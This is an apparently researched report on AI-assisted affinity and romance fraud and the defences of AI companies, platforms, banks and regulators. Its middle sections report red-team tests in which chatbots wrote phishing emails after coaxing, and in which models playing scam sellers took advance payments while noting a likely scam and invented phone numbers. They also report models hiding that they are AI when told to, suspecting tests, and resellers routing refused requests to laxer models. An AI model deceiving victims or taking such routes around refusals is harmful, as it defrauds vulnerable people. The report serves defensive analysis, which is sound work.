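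The FBI already has most of the data needed to measure how often fraud exploits group ties. Its Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) has received over 10 million complaints since 2000, including descriptions in the victims' own words. A language model could search these for mentions of churches, ethnic associations, political groups and investors' forums, and analysts could check a sample by hand. This would produce a yearly series starting long before ChatGPT, which no other source can offer.

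The series would also test the economic argument. If models have made it easy to pass as a member, complaints from groups of a few hundred people should have increased since 2023 relative to those from large groups, and more of them should involve outsiders. If small groups' share of complaints stayed flat while the total rose, the growth would more likely come from extra workers or reporting. Repeated surveys of the general population would still be necessary, because a change in victims' willingness to complain could produce either result.

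The GAO recommended in 2025 that the FBI, the FTC and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau adopt a common definition of a scam and produce one national estimate of losses. According to Bagdoyan, the FBI supports some shared classification of scam types but rejected both recommendations. It argues that producing estimates would divert resources from disrupting criminals, and that agencies with a statistical or consumer protection mandate, such as the FTC, are better placed to do so.

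## Tests of AI models' refusals, filters and account monitoring

AI companies can act while a scam is still running, because much of the text that scammers use passes through their systems. Complaints and court files record a scam after the victim has paid. An AI model can refuse a request it judges harmful, and a content filter, which is a separate classifier, can check messages for prohibited material. Through account monitoring, the company can also review patterns across a user's whole activity and ban the user if necessary.

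Dave Willner, who led OpenAI's trust and safety team in 2022 and 2023, told Reuters that one set of filters screens the user's request before the model receives it. The model then answers or refuses, and more filters screen the answer before the user sees it. Willner called the built-in defences against fraud "deeply imperfect" because they often reject legitimate requests and let criminal ones through.

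### Fraud that the text doesn't show

Refusals and filters work on text, but affinity fraud is usually a crime because of facts outside the text, such as a false identity, a return nobody is earning, or a payment that goes somewhere other than the buyer thinks. The Baptist Foundation's brochure about investments that touch countless lives would have been lawful from a solvent church lender. A monthly note on gold prices for conservative retirees is ordinary publishing if the writer is who he says he is and the coins exist. A request to write the note doesn't reveal whether these conditions hold, and the model has no way to check.

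Some frauds can be recognized from the requested text alone. Only a tax authority can send a genuine tax demand, so a private user who asks for one with a payment link reveals the fraud. Refusals also catch users who say they are committing fraud. But a pitch tailored to a group works by resembling what its members already read from honest writers, so the better the tailoring, the harder the pitch is for a filter to detect.

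The text can still be evidence of a scam when an account's messages are read together, even if each one looks innocent on its own. One request to write as an invented woman, like those OpenAI saw from Cambodian scammers in 2025, could come from a novelist, but forty requests that each continue her conversation with a different man almost certainly would not.

### Requests that models refuse

In 2025 Reuters reporters asked six chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok and Meta AI) for phishing emails aimed at older people. The chatbots mostly refused when the request made the purpose plain, but all six complied after mild coaxing or a simple pretext. Four also wrote fake tax demands or bank alerts after first refusing.

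The same request could get different answers. Grok refused one, then complied minutes later in a new session, writing an email that asked for the recipient's bank details. Gemini turned down one reporter and helped another with a similar request on the same day. Claude and Gemini both consistently refused another request, however. A scammer can exploit this randomness by asking again. If a model refuses nine times in ten, ten attempts will produce at least one answer about 65 percent of the time, but each attempt leaves a record that account monitoring can use.

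Reuters gave examples but no success rates, so its test shows that refusals can fail but not how often. Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute measured success rates in *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*. With help from law enforcement specialists, they wrote series of twelve requests that followed a romance scam, the impersonation of a chief executive or an identity theft from planning to evading detection. They sent a total of 20,088 requests to 14 models.

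The 14 models refused or offered only generic material in 88.5 percent of cases, and produced something a criminal could use at once in 5.6 percent. Two of them were open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, that someone had retrained to remove their safeguards. These two produced immediately usable material 22.5 percent of the time. If all 14 models got the same number of requests, the other twelve did so about 3 percent of the time. The models gave more help with requests that sounded harmless than with openly criminal ones.

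Mai and colleagues conclude that current models add relatively little to what a fraudster could find out anyway. But they measured help with planning and preparing a crime, and workers in scam compounds already have playbooks for that. A model that refuses to explain how to run a romance scam can still help these workers by translating an affectionate message into Portuguese.

### Models in the scammer's seat

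Squire (2026), in *I Do Intend to Deliver*, tested whether current models would conduct a scam conversation themselves. Squire, who works at the security company F-Secure, had ten models play a marketplace seller who offers free patio furniture but asks for a $70 delivery fee in advance. In the real scam, the furniture never arrives. Each model held 120 conversations, in which it also played the buyer as one of four characters ranging from credulous to guarded.

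| Model | Refused, or warned the buyer | Agreed to payment on delivery | Buyer left, or nothing settled | Buyer paid in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1 | 2 | 13 | 104 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 102 |
| Kimi K3 | 13 | 4 | 4 | 99 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | 0 | 1 | 27 | 92 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol Pro | 0 | 29 | 1 | 90 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0 | 12 | 19 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 41 | 1 | 78 |
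| Muse Spark | 55 | 1 | 6 | 58 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 7 | 88 | 0 | 25 |
| Grok 4.7 | 120 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Buyers paid in 737 of the 1,200 conversations. Running the models for both sides of every conversation cost $18.12 in total, or about 2.5 cents per payment, so the price of running a model is no obstacle to this scam.

Opus refused about as often as GLM, but buyers paid GLM four times as often. Opus usually stayed in the conversation and let the buyer pay when the furniture arrived. This protects the buyer because a thief gets nothing, while an honest seller still earns the fee. A model can't see the seller's intent, so insisting on terms that are safe either way is probably better than guessing. This only works when the model conducts the conversation, because a person who copies its text into a chat can leave out the safe terms.

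It is unclear how many of the 737 payments count as scams. The instructions told the model to discourage pickup and get money in advance, which are warning signs, but they never said that the furniture wouldn't come. An honest seller who delivers might give a chatbot similar instructions. In 133 of the paid conversations, the model identified a possible scam in its reasoning or messages and took the money anyway, which supports Squire's reading. In many of the others, it may have taken its instructions at face value, as it would with a fraudster's newsletter.

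The clearest misconduct was inventing identities. Guarded buyers wanted a person they could find again if something went wrong. Kimi gave them a made-up phone number in 16 conversations and DeepSeek did so in eight, and all 24 buyers paid. In affinity fraud, shared membership gives victims similar reassurance, and a model that invents a phone number could presumably also invent membership in a parish.

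The payment rates don't show how often human victims would pay. Squire's instructions made most of the buyers willing to pay on easy terms, and a more suspicious model would be both a tougher buyer and a more careful seller. Squire could read the models' reasoning in 934 conversations, and in 90 of them it showed suspicion of a test. Most of these cases involved Opus and Kimi, which may have made them look slightly safer. The test also covers only one scam. Many consumer agencies have described it, so the models' training data probably included accounts of it, but a pitch written for one congregation would be less familiar.

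Muse also played the buyer, and in 35 conversations the buyer's reasoning treated one of Muse's warnings as a possible prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text a model reads. After the buyer dismissed one warning, the seller went back to the pitch and the buyer paid. People who let AI agents shop for them could lose money this way.

Grok's record shows that developers can change how readily a model refuses. In 2025 it wrote scam emails for Reuters, sometimes with little prompting, and in November 2026 it refused all 120 times. But it would presumably also refuse the seller with a van.

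### Asking whether it is a machine

A model could also protect people by disclosing that it is an AI. Gressel and colleagues tested this in GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, using the instructions from their WhatsApp trial, which told the model to pose as a person. They asked each model five plain questions about its identity, 20 times per question. No model disclosed that it was an AI in any of the 300 attempts.

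Those models are now old, and five questions is a small sample. *RealityTest* (2026), also from the AI Security Institute, collected questions from 784 people in 49 countries and put the direct ones to 17 text models playing roles such as a customer service agent or a companion. When given no instruction about disclosure, the models revealed that they were AI between 8 and 92 percent of the time, and less often in roles that involved deceiving someone. The wording of the question explained more of the variation than the choice of model did, which is a reason to distrust results from only five questions.

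The researchers then added one sentence to the instructions of the three best-performing text models and the three best-performing speech models, telling them to hide that they were AI. Disclosure fell to between 3 and 27 percent. This is weak protection, since any scammer who automates his chats will include such a sentence.

Many people would never ask whether they are talking to a machine. Only 31 percent of the participants' questions were direct, although the researchers had told them to find out. Direct questions were rarer in dating scenarios, probably because people don't want to insult a real match. If 31 percent of victims asked once and the model disclosed that it was an AI 27 percent of the time, about 8 percent would find out.

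Disclosure rules also don't help in the most common arrangement in the compounds, where a worker copies text from ChatGPT into a chat. The victim is talking to a person and can't question the model. The rules therefore mainly address scams that run without workers, which are still a future danger.

### Filters that found nothing, or nearly nothing

Gressel and colleagues also tested three content filters that developers can add to their products. They had GPT-4.1 write 250 romance-scam dialogues, each covering seven days of friendly chat and ending before any request for money. Three experts in these scams checked 40 percent of the dialogues for realism. The researchers also generated 250 tax scams, 250 marketplace scams involving fake overpayments and 250 ordinary chats. They counted a dialogue as flagged if any message set off the filter.

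| Filter | Tax scams flagged | Overpayment scams flagged | Romance scams flagged | Ordinary chats flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | 244 | 189 | 5 | 1 |
| Moderation API (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | 47 | 1 |
| Perspective API (Google) | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Llama Guard's results fit the argument about intent. The filter caught nearly all the tax scams, which contain threats and demands, and almost none of the romance scams, which contain flattery. The other two filters caught no tax scams, but they look mainly for abuse and toxic language, so they were the wrong tools and their results are little evidence of how well a purpose-built fraud filter would do.

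The researchers read the flagged romance dialogues and found that harmless lines had triggered every flag. OpenAI's filter, for instance, had classed affectionate teasing as harassment. The researchers therefore report that the filters detected 0.0 percent of the romance scams. That is right if detection means recognising the scam, but it leaves out that OpenAI's filter flagged 47 romance dialogues and only one ordinary chat, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

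The filter flagged 18.8 percent of the romance dialogues and one in 250 ordinary chats. Length might explain some of this gap, because a longer dialogue gives a filter more chances to make an error. The romance dialogues ran to between 210 and 350 messages, so an error on about one message in 1,300 would be enough to flag 18.8 percent of them. At the same error rate, the ordinary chats would have had to be about five messages long to produce one flag in 250. If they were longer than that, the filter was responding to something in the romance dialogues, most likely the flirting.

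Gressel and colleagues used ordinary chats as the comparison for the filter. A comparison with genuine courtships of equal length would settle whether it detects fraud or only flirting, since honest couples flirt too. A filter that reacts to flirting would at best show a bank or a platform which conversations have become intimate, and most intimate conversations are not criminal.

### Reading whole conversations

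Filters that judge one message at a time miss most of the evidence. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) describes a detector that keeps a running summary of the conversation. On a benchmark of 278 conversations, 128 of them scams, it caught 126 of the scams. A version that looked at single messages caught 32, all of which the summary-based detector also caught. The summary-based detector also flagged scams sooner, after about five turns on average instead of eight.

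General-purpose models can also recognise scams. *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection* (Topcuoglu, 2026) tested them on real scams without any special training. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones, and general-purpose models did better on unfamiliar scams than models trained to detect scams. The second result matters for affinity fraud because a pitch for a new community is always somewhat unfamiliar.

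*PreScam* (2026) drew 11,573 conversational scams from nearly 178,000 reports by the public and tested whether models could predict the scammer's next move and tell whether the conversation was nearing its end. The models picked up some cues but struggled to track how the risk grew from turn to turn. A romance-investment scam can involve weeks of harmless conversation, so a defence that needs to act before the payment has to predict how the conversation will develop.

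An AI company may also see only part of a conversation. When a scam worker pastes in one message for translation, the company sees that message but not the rest of the courtship, which is in a messaging app. A detector that catches 126 of 128 complete conversations might catch far fewer from fragments.

### When almost every alarm is false

Nearly half of the conversations in that benchmark were scams. Scams are rare in ordinary use, so a larger share of a filter's alarms would be false. Suppose, for illustration, that one conversation in 10,000 involves a scam, and that a filter catches 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. Among a million conversations, it would catch 90 of the 100 scams and flag 9,999 honest conversations, so fewer than 1 percent of its alarms would be correct.

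The table applies other rates to the same invented million, including two pairs from real tests.

| Filter | Scams caught, out of 100 | Honest conversations flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% caught, 1% false alarms (invented) | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 90% caught, 0.01% false alarms (invented) | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| 18.8% caught, 0.4% false alarms (OpenAI's filter on the romance dialogues) | 19 | 4,000 | 0.5% |
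| 93.1% caught, 5% false alarms (a monitor for hacking) | 93 | 49,995 | 0.2% |

The last row comes from *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026), which tests a monitor that reads a model's internal activity instead of its text. When set to flag at most 5 percent of harmless sessions, the monitor caught 93.1 percent of the harmful passages, while a language model reading the text caught 72.7 percent. The monitor slowed the system by 0.6 percent, so a company could run it on everything and pass the alarms to a slower check. Companies should not cut off customers based on an alarm alone.

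Because scam workers repeat themselves, counting flagged conversations per account makes reviews more accurate. Suppose each of a million users holds 50 conversations, and 100 of the users are scammers who use all of theirs for scams. With the 90 percent filter, a company that reviewed only accounts with five or more flagged conversations would review practically all the scammers and about 146 honest users. About two in five reviews would then find a scammer, instead of fewer than one in a hundred. A threshold of ten would spare nearly every honest user.

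False alarms don't fall at random across users, so counting alarms per account removes accidental errors but still flags people whose lawful work resembles fraud. A novelist writing about a romance scam would set off the filter day after day, as would a bank's fraud trainer and perhaps the editor of an honest newsletter about gold and government debt. Somebody therefore still has to look at the account.

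### What gave the networks away

Since 2025, OpenAI's investigators have described several accounts used for scams, which they identified mostly from evidence other than the messages to victims. OpenAI's *Operation “Wrong Number”* (2025) describes a network in Cambodia that texted offers of well-paid, trivial tasks to apparently random British mobile numbers, one of which happened to belong to an OpenAI investigator. The same supposed employers appeared repeatedly in different users' ChatGPT conversations, and the users alternated between translating incoming messages into Chinese and translating replies from Chinese.

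Another investigator received a text that led to WhatsApp groups posing as an investment firm, according to OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025). About half a dozen accounts took part in the conversation, one as the expert and the others as investors with varying degrees of confidence. The scammers had translated the entire conversation from Chinese in a single block. Messages in a real group chat arrive one at a time from different people, so a finished script is strong evidence of fraud. It is also stronger evidence that the investment club was staged than the FBI's remark that some members may be bots, but the only use of AI it shows is translation.

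Investigators are more likely to receive a scam message by chance when the scam is indiscriminate. In an invented example, if a company had 50 investigators among 300 million phone numbers, a campaign of six million random texts would reach one of them on average. A scammer who writes only to the 200 members of a church forum would almost never reach one.

Tips from other companies can make up for some of that. OpenAI began investigating the Poipet network after a lead from WhatsApp, and exposed it in July 2026. A messaging service can see the accounts that contact the targets, which OpenAI can't. Meta had also found activity related to the Cambodian romance-investment group that OpenAI described in February 2025.

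Once investigators had a lead, they found much of the remaining evidence in the scammers' office work. The Poipet users kept staff records and made images of forged passports, legal notices and share-purchase confirmations. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes how members of the dating scam against Indonesian men had ChatGPT write daily reports. These gave each target a "kill" value, the scammers' estimate of how much a final demand could extract. One user who wanted tax advice gave his occupation as "scammer". A second network posed as lawyers who recover money for fraud victims, and made fake bar association cards and attorney registration records.

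All of these operations were large, badly disciplined or both. A lone promoter in a congregation keeps no staff records and needs no translation, and his requests would look like a church newsletter editor's. Account monitoring therefore works better against industrial scams that target strangers than against insiders who defraud their own community.

Anthropic (2025) describes a romance-scam bot built on AI models, and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a network of fake dating apps that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The company says it picks notable cases over typical ones. In its work on hacking, Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned in a year, but it included only bans with enough detail to study. These reports therefore don't show how much misuse there is or what share of it companies catch.

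The companies could measure the share of scam accounts they catch by having outside testers open 100 accounts and behave as scam-compound workers do. If a company caught 60, its true detection rate would probably be between 50 and 70 percent. A few of the accounts should imitate a small religious or investors' community, since the published cases don't cover those.

### How banned users return

Scam centres often start again with some changes after a ban, according to OpenAI. Some Cambodian operations began asking ChatGPT to remove a punctuation mark that readers associate with AI. After WhatsApp closed the investment groups that had reached the investigator, the scammers told their targets that a competitor had falsely reported them. Targets who already trusted the expert could easily have believed this.

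OpenAI says it took steps to make it harder for the Poipet network to regain access, and Anthropic has described watching for new accounts after some of its bans. Neither company says how many banned users got back in. A scammer using the free version of ChatGPT probably loses little from a ban beyond the time it takes to open another account.

Providers see even less when scammers reach a model through a middleman, as they do with the software that resells models to scam compounds. In a case about biological research, Anthropic found a reseller that had evaded its regional blocks and later, when Claude refused requests, sent them to models with looser safeguards. Under that arrangement, a request gets through if any of the models accepts it. Grok refused every request in Squire's test, but a reseller could have sent them all to GLM, which refused none.

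Scammers can spread their work across AI services without a middleman. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the groups it bans increasingly seem to use several companies' models. Some users also split a job into pieces. One hacker whom Anthropic banned had nine out of ten openly malicious requests refused, but the safeguards worked less consistently when he spread the work over small later sessions. Affinity fraudsters hardly need to split up their requests, because these look harmless even when whole.

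A gang can avoid all three defences by running an open-weight model on its own computers, where it faces no account review, can leave out the filters and can retrain the model until it stops refusing. Such models are probably good enough for scams, since CHATTERBOX used one to keep hundreds of scammers talking in 2025. Yet the compound insiders all used ChatGPT, where a company could monitor them. This is partly because ChatGPT is convenient, and the gangs may not have felt enough pressure to switch. Bans would be most useful while gangs still rely on such services, but each successful round gives them another reason to leave.

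### What stricter refusals would cost

Companies could refuse more requests, but they would also block honest users. With the hypothetical filter, blocking every flagged conversation would interrupt 111 honest ones for each scam stopped. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Reuters that having the least restrictive policies helps attract users. Willner likewise thinks companies balance strictness against competitiveness. Commercial interest is a poor reason to help a scammer, but the effect on honest users also matters.

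Some people who ask AI models to write scam messages are trying to prevent fraud. Gressel and colleagues could test filters only because GPT-4.1 wrote hundreds of scam dialogues when asked, and the Ontario researchers used AI tools to make the scam posts on which they tested warnings. Banks and churches that train people to recognise fraud also need convincing examples. A scammer can claim to be any of these people, and the model can't check, so a company would have to verify users' identities before it could safely relax its rules for them.

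People who suspect a scam paste the messages into ChatGPT millions of times a month, according to OpenAI, which estimates that people use the service to identify scams up to three times more often than to run them. That ratio is too high if many scammers go undetected. If it is roughly right, a filter that recognised scam text perfectly and treated everyone who submitted it as a scammer would be wrong up to three times in four, and refusing to help a potential victim could cost them their savings.

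Filters tuned to affinity fraud would do the most harm to honest religious and political writers. INDXcoin's promoter talked about sowing and tithing, as does any pastor who asks for donations. A filter that associated those words with fraud would interfere with thousands of lawful appeals in communities that already distrust large institutions. If members came to believe that AI companies were censoring their church, the next promoter who told them so could defraud them more easily.

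## What platforms, banks and warnings can stop

A scammer who loses a ChatGPT account loses a writing tool. To get the victim's money, he also needs an advertisement or a profile, a place to chat, and a bank or crypto exchange that will carry the payment. Other companies run those services, and each can interrupt the scam.

### Advertisements

Many investment clubs recruit through paid advertising. In March 2025 federal prosecutors in Illinois said the FBI had seized $214 million from the promoters of one such scheme. Facebook and Instagram advertisements led people into WhatsApp groups, where men in China posing as American advisers persuaded them to buy a Chinese stock at an inflated price. The case appears in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, a collection of the news agency's 2025 stories about Meta, which owns all three services.

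Those stories are based on internal Meta documents. In late 2024 the company projected that about 10 percent of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. In another document, it estimated that users saw 15 billion advertisements with clear signs of fraud every day, and that these earned it about $7 billion a year. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, replied that the documents "present a selective view". He called the 10 percent estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate advertisements, but declined to give a corrected figure. He also said that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen 58 percent in 18 months.

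According to the documents, Meta's systems estimate the chance that an advertiser is a fraudster and ban the advertiser only if it is at least 95 percent. Below that, Meta charges likely fraudsters extra, which Stone says makes them less competitive in its advertising auctions. A 95 percent threshold makes sense only if banning an honest advertiser does 19 times as much harm as letting a fraudulent one continue. That ratio is hard to defend for investment advertisements, where one victim can lose a pension and a wrongly banned firm can appeal.

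Meta's advertising system can also do some of the scammer's targeting. It shows people more of what they click on, so someone who clicks on one scam is likely to see others. Jeff Horwitz, one of the reporters, placed test advertisements that promised 10 percent a week. They reached more than 20,000 people and drew over three dozen inquiries. Meta's software offered him ten AI-made variants, some showing people of different ethnicities, and an option to test which did best. A fraudster who accepted would get advertisements crudely tailored to different groups without learning anything about those groups.

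Meta removed more than 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, according to its *Fighting Scammers and Protecting People With New Technology and Partnerships* (2026). Its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) adds that 92 percent came down before anyone reported them. Neither figure shows what share of scam advertisements Meta catches. The 92 percent is a share of the advertisements Meta removed, so one that ran unnoticed for a month doesn't lower it. The 159 million can't be compared with the 15 billion a day either, because the 15 billion counts views.

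Outsiders' counts can be unreliable too. Japanese regulators searched Meta's public library of advertisements for obvious scams. According to the Reuters stories, Meta staff worked out which search terms the regulators were using, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted what looked fraudulent, until on some days the searches found nothing. Stone says this is not misleading because the deleted advertisements also disappear from the platforms. Each deletion does help, but after such a clean-up the searches no longer measure how common scams are.

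On 3 December 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had broken EU law by failing to protect users from scam advertisements. Its *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) says that Meta had not adequately assessed the risk from AI-made videos of public figures, or put in place measures to detect fake accounts created to post scams in bulk. Meta "firmly" rejected the findings, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026). A final decision against Meta could bring a fine of up to 6 percent of its worldwide revenue, or about $12 billion on 2025 figures. Meta's planners had expected penalties of up to $1 billion.

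### Checking who pays for the advertisement

Advertiser verification means a platform checks an advertiser's identity document before accepting payment. Without it, a banned fraudster can sign up again with a new email address. Taiwan made verification compulsory for financial advertisers in 2023 and for all advertisers on the big platforms a year later, with a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam advertisement. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its profit in Taiwan, and the company complied.

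The table gives the before-and-after figures from the Reuters stories. The Chinese row covers an enforcement team, not identity checks, but it shows what happened when the effort stopped.

| Place and measure | Change | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, stricter rules over about a year | Investment scam advertisements down 96% | Taiwan's digital ministry |
| Taiwan, the same rules | Impersonation advertisements down 94% | Taiwan's digital ministry |
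| Taiwan and Singapore, verification alone | Scam advertisements down by up to 29% at once | Meta's internal tests |
| China, special anti-fraud team in late 2024 | Banned advertising fell from 19% to 9% of Chinese revenue, then rose to 16% after the team disbanded | Meta's internal estimates |

The 96 percent and 29 percent figures measure different things. The ministry measured two kinds of scam after Taiwan had also built an AI scanner, opened a reporting portal and begun fining Meta. Meta's tests isolated the immediate effect of verification on scam advertisements in general. Both parties had an interest in their figure, since Taiwan was defending its law and Meta was resisting similar laws elsewhere. If both figures are roughly right, identity checks accounted for a minority of the reduction and the threat of fines for much of the rest. Neither figure measures how much money people lost.

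Meta's staff also found that when the system could no longer show an advertisement in Taiwan, it showed it more often in other countries, which recovered much of the revenue. One document concluded that "this would go for harm as well", meaning that some of the harm prevented in Taiwan would move to other countries. The staff thought that only worldwide verification would avoid this.

Meta plans for verified advertisers to bring in 90 percent of its advertising revenue by the end of 2026, up from 70 percent. Asked why the goal wasn't 100 percent, the company told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that verification works best as part of a "multi-layered, risk-based approach". The remaining 10 percent would still be worth about $20 billion a year, more than Meta had projected from scams and banned goods in 2024. The plan's protection depends on how well Meta identifies risky advertisers.

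Verification has gaps even where it applies. Consultants whom Meta hired to study its Chinese business found that fraudsters could easily buy other people's accounts and used AI to forge documents in case Meta asked for them. Identity checks also don't stop people who commit fraud under their own names, as the Colorado pastor who sold INDXcoin did. Verification mostly stops strangers who hide where they are, the fraudsters AI has helped most.

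### Accounts and fake members

Meta says it removed 10.9 million Facebook and Instagram accounts linked to scam centres in 2025. In one operation with police forces, it disabled more than 150,000 accounts, and Thai police arrested 21 people. Digital Journal's *Meta acts against 3.7 mn scammers' accounts with Singapore police help* (2026) reports a larger joint effort this September.

How much account removals hurt a gang depends on how quickly the platform makes them. Compound workers told Gressel and colleagues that the identities behind their profiles cost $70 to $100 each. In the invented example from the profit formula, each approach earns 80 cents before the cost of messages and accounts if paid staff hold the conversations, and $2.60 if a model does. A gang with paid staff therefore loses money if the platform closes each account within roughly 90 to 125 approaches, depending on what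 the identity cost. For a gang using a model, the threshold is about 27 to 38 approaches. Because the model makes conversations cheaper, the platform has to act about three times as fast for the same effect.

The 10.9 million accounts can't all have cost $70 each, because the gangs would have spent over $750 million on them. Most were probably cheap, quickly made profiles, and each of those adds as much to the removal count as an aged account with a convincing history.

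Fake members of an investment club are harder to find than accounts that send mass messages. In 2022 Meta discovered a network of at least 100,000 accounts posing as American soldiers in war zones, which sent millions of messages a week, a volume that stands out. A staged club may need only ten accounts, which talk mostly to one another and to a few dozen real people. A platform has to look for signs that accounts are connected, such as sharing devices or joining the same groups within minutes of each other. Platforms probably have the best chance of catching a gang when it reuses its fake members, as the operators of the four clubs in the SEC's complaint might have done.

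A hijacked account defeats this kind of search, because its history and friends are real. In October 2024 someone took over the Facebook account of a recruiter for the Royal Canadian Air Force, added a picture of a fake badge with her face and announced that she was "crypto currency certified". Later posts said she had bought land for a dream home and wanted her friends to have the same chance. Mike Lavery, a former army officer who had worked with her years earlier, invested and lost C$40,000. "I thought I was talking to a trusted friend", he told Reuters. At least four other military colleagues lost money.

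An outsider committed this affinity fraud by exploiting a member's stolen standing, and it did not require AI. User reports failed to stop it sooner because they got too little attention. The recruiter estimates that Meta received more than 100 reports from dozens of people before it took the account offline, over a month after the theft. According to a 2023 document, Meta was ignoring or wrongly rejecting 96 percent of valid reports of scam messages and hoped to reduce that to 75 percent. When dozens of a person's friends report that she has lost control of her account, they provide evidence that no text filter has. A platform could block the account from sending messages until the owner proves her identity, which would do little harm to anyone if the reports were wrong.

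Platforms' own rules sometimes let scams through. Singapore's police sent Meta 146 examples of scams targeting people there, and Meta's staff found that only 23 percent broke the company's policies. The rest violated "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". AI companies' filters have the same problem with affinity fraud.

### Private groups

Most of these scams soon move to a private chat. WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end, so only the participants' devices can read them. The company can't search chats for scam offers, such as a professor's promise to double everyone's money. It can still see which numbers belong to a group and when they joined, and it receives recent messages if a member reports the chat.

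Fraud can go unnoticed in a closed community even without encryption. The operator of a private Facebook group or a church mailing list can read everything, but members rarely report one another, and a trusted member's pitch looks like the rest of the conversation. Meta's documents mention people selling fake cures in groups for cancer patients, where members share a frightening problem and have reason to trust one another. The company classes such scams as "organic" because they use no paid advertising, and estimated in December 2024 that its users encountered 22 billion organic scam attempts a day.

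Software could scan messages on the user's own phone, before encryption or after decryption. If it reported suspicious chats to the company or the police, it would expose 111 honest conversations for each scam reported, at the false-alarm rate assumed earlier for a text filter. In a congregation's group, those conversations could be about illnesses, troubled marriages or religious doubt, and in a political group they would include opinions that members may not want a company or a government to hold. A government could later order the company to search for something other than fraud.

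A scanner that warned only the user would avoid most of this, because nothing would leave the phone. Meta has chosen a middle course. When a chat with a new contact shows signs of a common scam, Meta warns the user and asks whether to send recent messages to an AI for review. Users keep control of their messages, but those who most need the review already trust the scammer and have little reason to accept it. Because the tool applies to new contacts, it would not have helped Lavery, who thought he was talking to an old colleague.

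### Payments

A payee check compares the name the payer types with the name on the receiving account and warns of a mismatch. British banks began offering it in 2020, Australian banks began introducing it in July 2025, and banks in the euro area have had to offer it since October 2025. It works against false invoices, because the account doesn't belong to the supplier named on the invoice. It does little against affinity fraud, because the names can match. The Baptist Foundation's account carried the foundation's name, and victims of fake crypto platforms often send money first to their own account at a genuine exchange.

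A delay gives the victim time to talk to someone, and the bank time to ask questions. Since October 2024 British banks have been able to hold a payment for up to 72 extra hours when they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. Singapore has gone further. Since July 2025 its police have had the legal power to order banks to restrict the account of a person they believe is about to pay a scammer, even if that person insists everything is fine. The government introduced this power because some victims keep paying after the police have warned them.

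Liability rules decide who bears the loss when the victim made the payment willingly, having been deceived about its purpose.

| Place | Rule for payments the victim made | Does it help with a fake investment? |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Since October 2024 the sending and receiving banks share the refund, up to £85,000, unless the customer was grossly negligent | Yes, for domestic bank transfers to someone else's account; no for crypto |
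| European Union | Existing law mainly covers payments the customer did not authorise; a text agreed in November 2025 adds refunds when a scammer impersonates the bank, and liability for banks with poor fraud controls | Only if the bank's controls fell short |
| Australia | A law of February 2025 creates duties for banks, phone companies and online platforms, with fines and compensation for breaches | Only if a company failed in a duty |
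| Singapore | Since December 2024 banks, and after them phone companies, pay for certain phishing losses if they neglected set duties | No |
| United States | Banks are rarely liable | Rarely |

Britain's rule is the most generous and has the clearest outcome. In its first nine months, banks returned close to nine-tenths of the money lost in cases the rule covered. This doesn't show that fewer people fell for scams, but the rule should reduce fraud over time because a bank that hosts mule accounts now pays half of each refund. The rule excludes ordinary commercial disputes, however, which could matter a good deal for affinity fraud. A church foundation with real buildings and audited accounts looks like a struggling business until somebody proves fraud, so a bank could refuse refunds for years.

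The European text also makes online platforms liable to banks that have refunded customers, if the platform knew about fraudulent content and left it up. Britain's government announced a fraud strategy in March 2026 that gives technology companies more responsibility, but critics told The Record that it adds few firm obligations. Australia's fall in scam losses came before its new law, so the law can't be credited for it.

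American victims mostly bear their own losses. *Scams in the US are at a record high* (Mendoza, Linderman and Kinetz, 2026) describes interviews with 58 people who had lost money, only one of whom got any back, through a rare settlement with her bank. Some ended up owing more. Susan Bivins, a retired nurse, emptied her retirement accounts for a man posing as a federal agent and then received an $80,000 tax bill on the withdrawals. A tax change that took effect in 2018 removed the deduction that might have helped her, and a bill before Congress would restore it.

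Making platforms liable for users' losses could give them a financial reason to verify advertisers. Meta estimated that verifying every advertiser would cost about $2 billion to introduce and up to 4.8 percent of revenue (about $7.9 billion in 2024). In another analysis, it estimated that liability rules in Europe and Britain could cost it as much as $9.3 billion. At the highest estimates, liability in those markets alone would cost nearly as much as verifying advertisers worldwide, and adding the United States would probably push it higher. Verification would not remove all of the liability, but the comparison may explain why Meta preferred to wait for laws that forced it to act.

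### Freezing money after it has left

The FBI can sometimes freeze stolen money after a payment has gone through. When a victim reports a transfer quickly, the bureau's Recovery Asset Team asks the receiving bank to freeze the money. If the money has moved to a second account, the team can pursue it there too. In 2025 the team handled 3,900 incidents involving $1.16 billion and froze $679 million, or 58 percent of the money.

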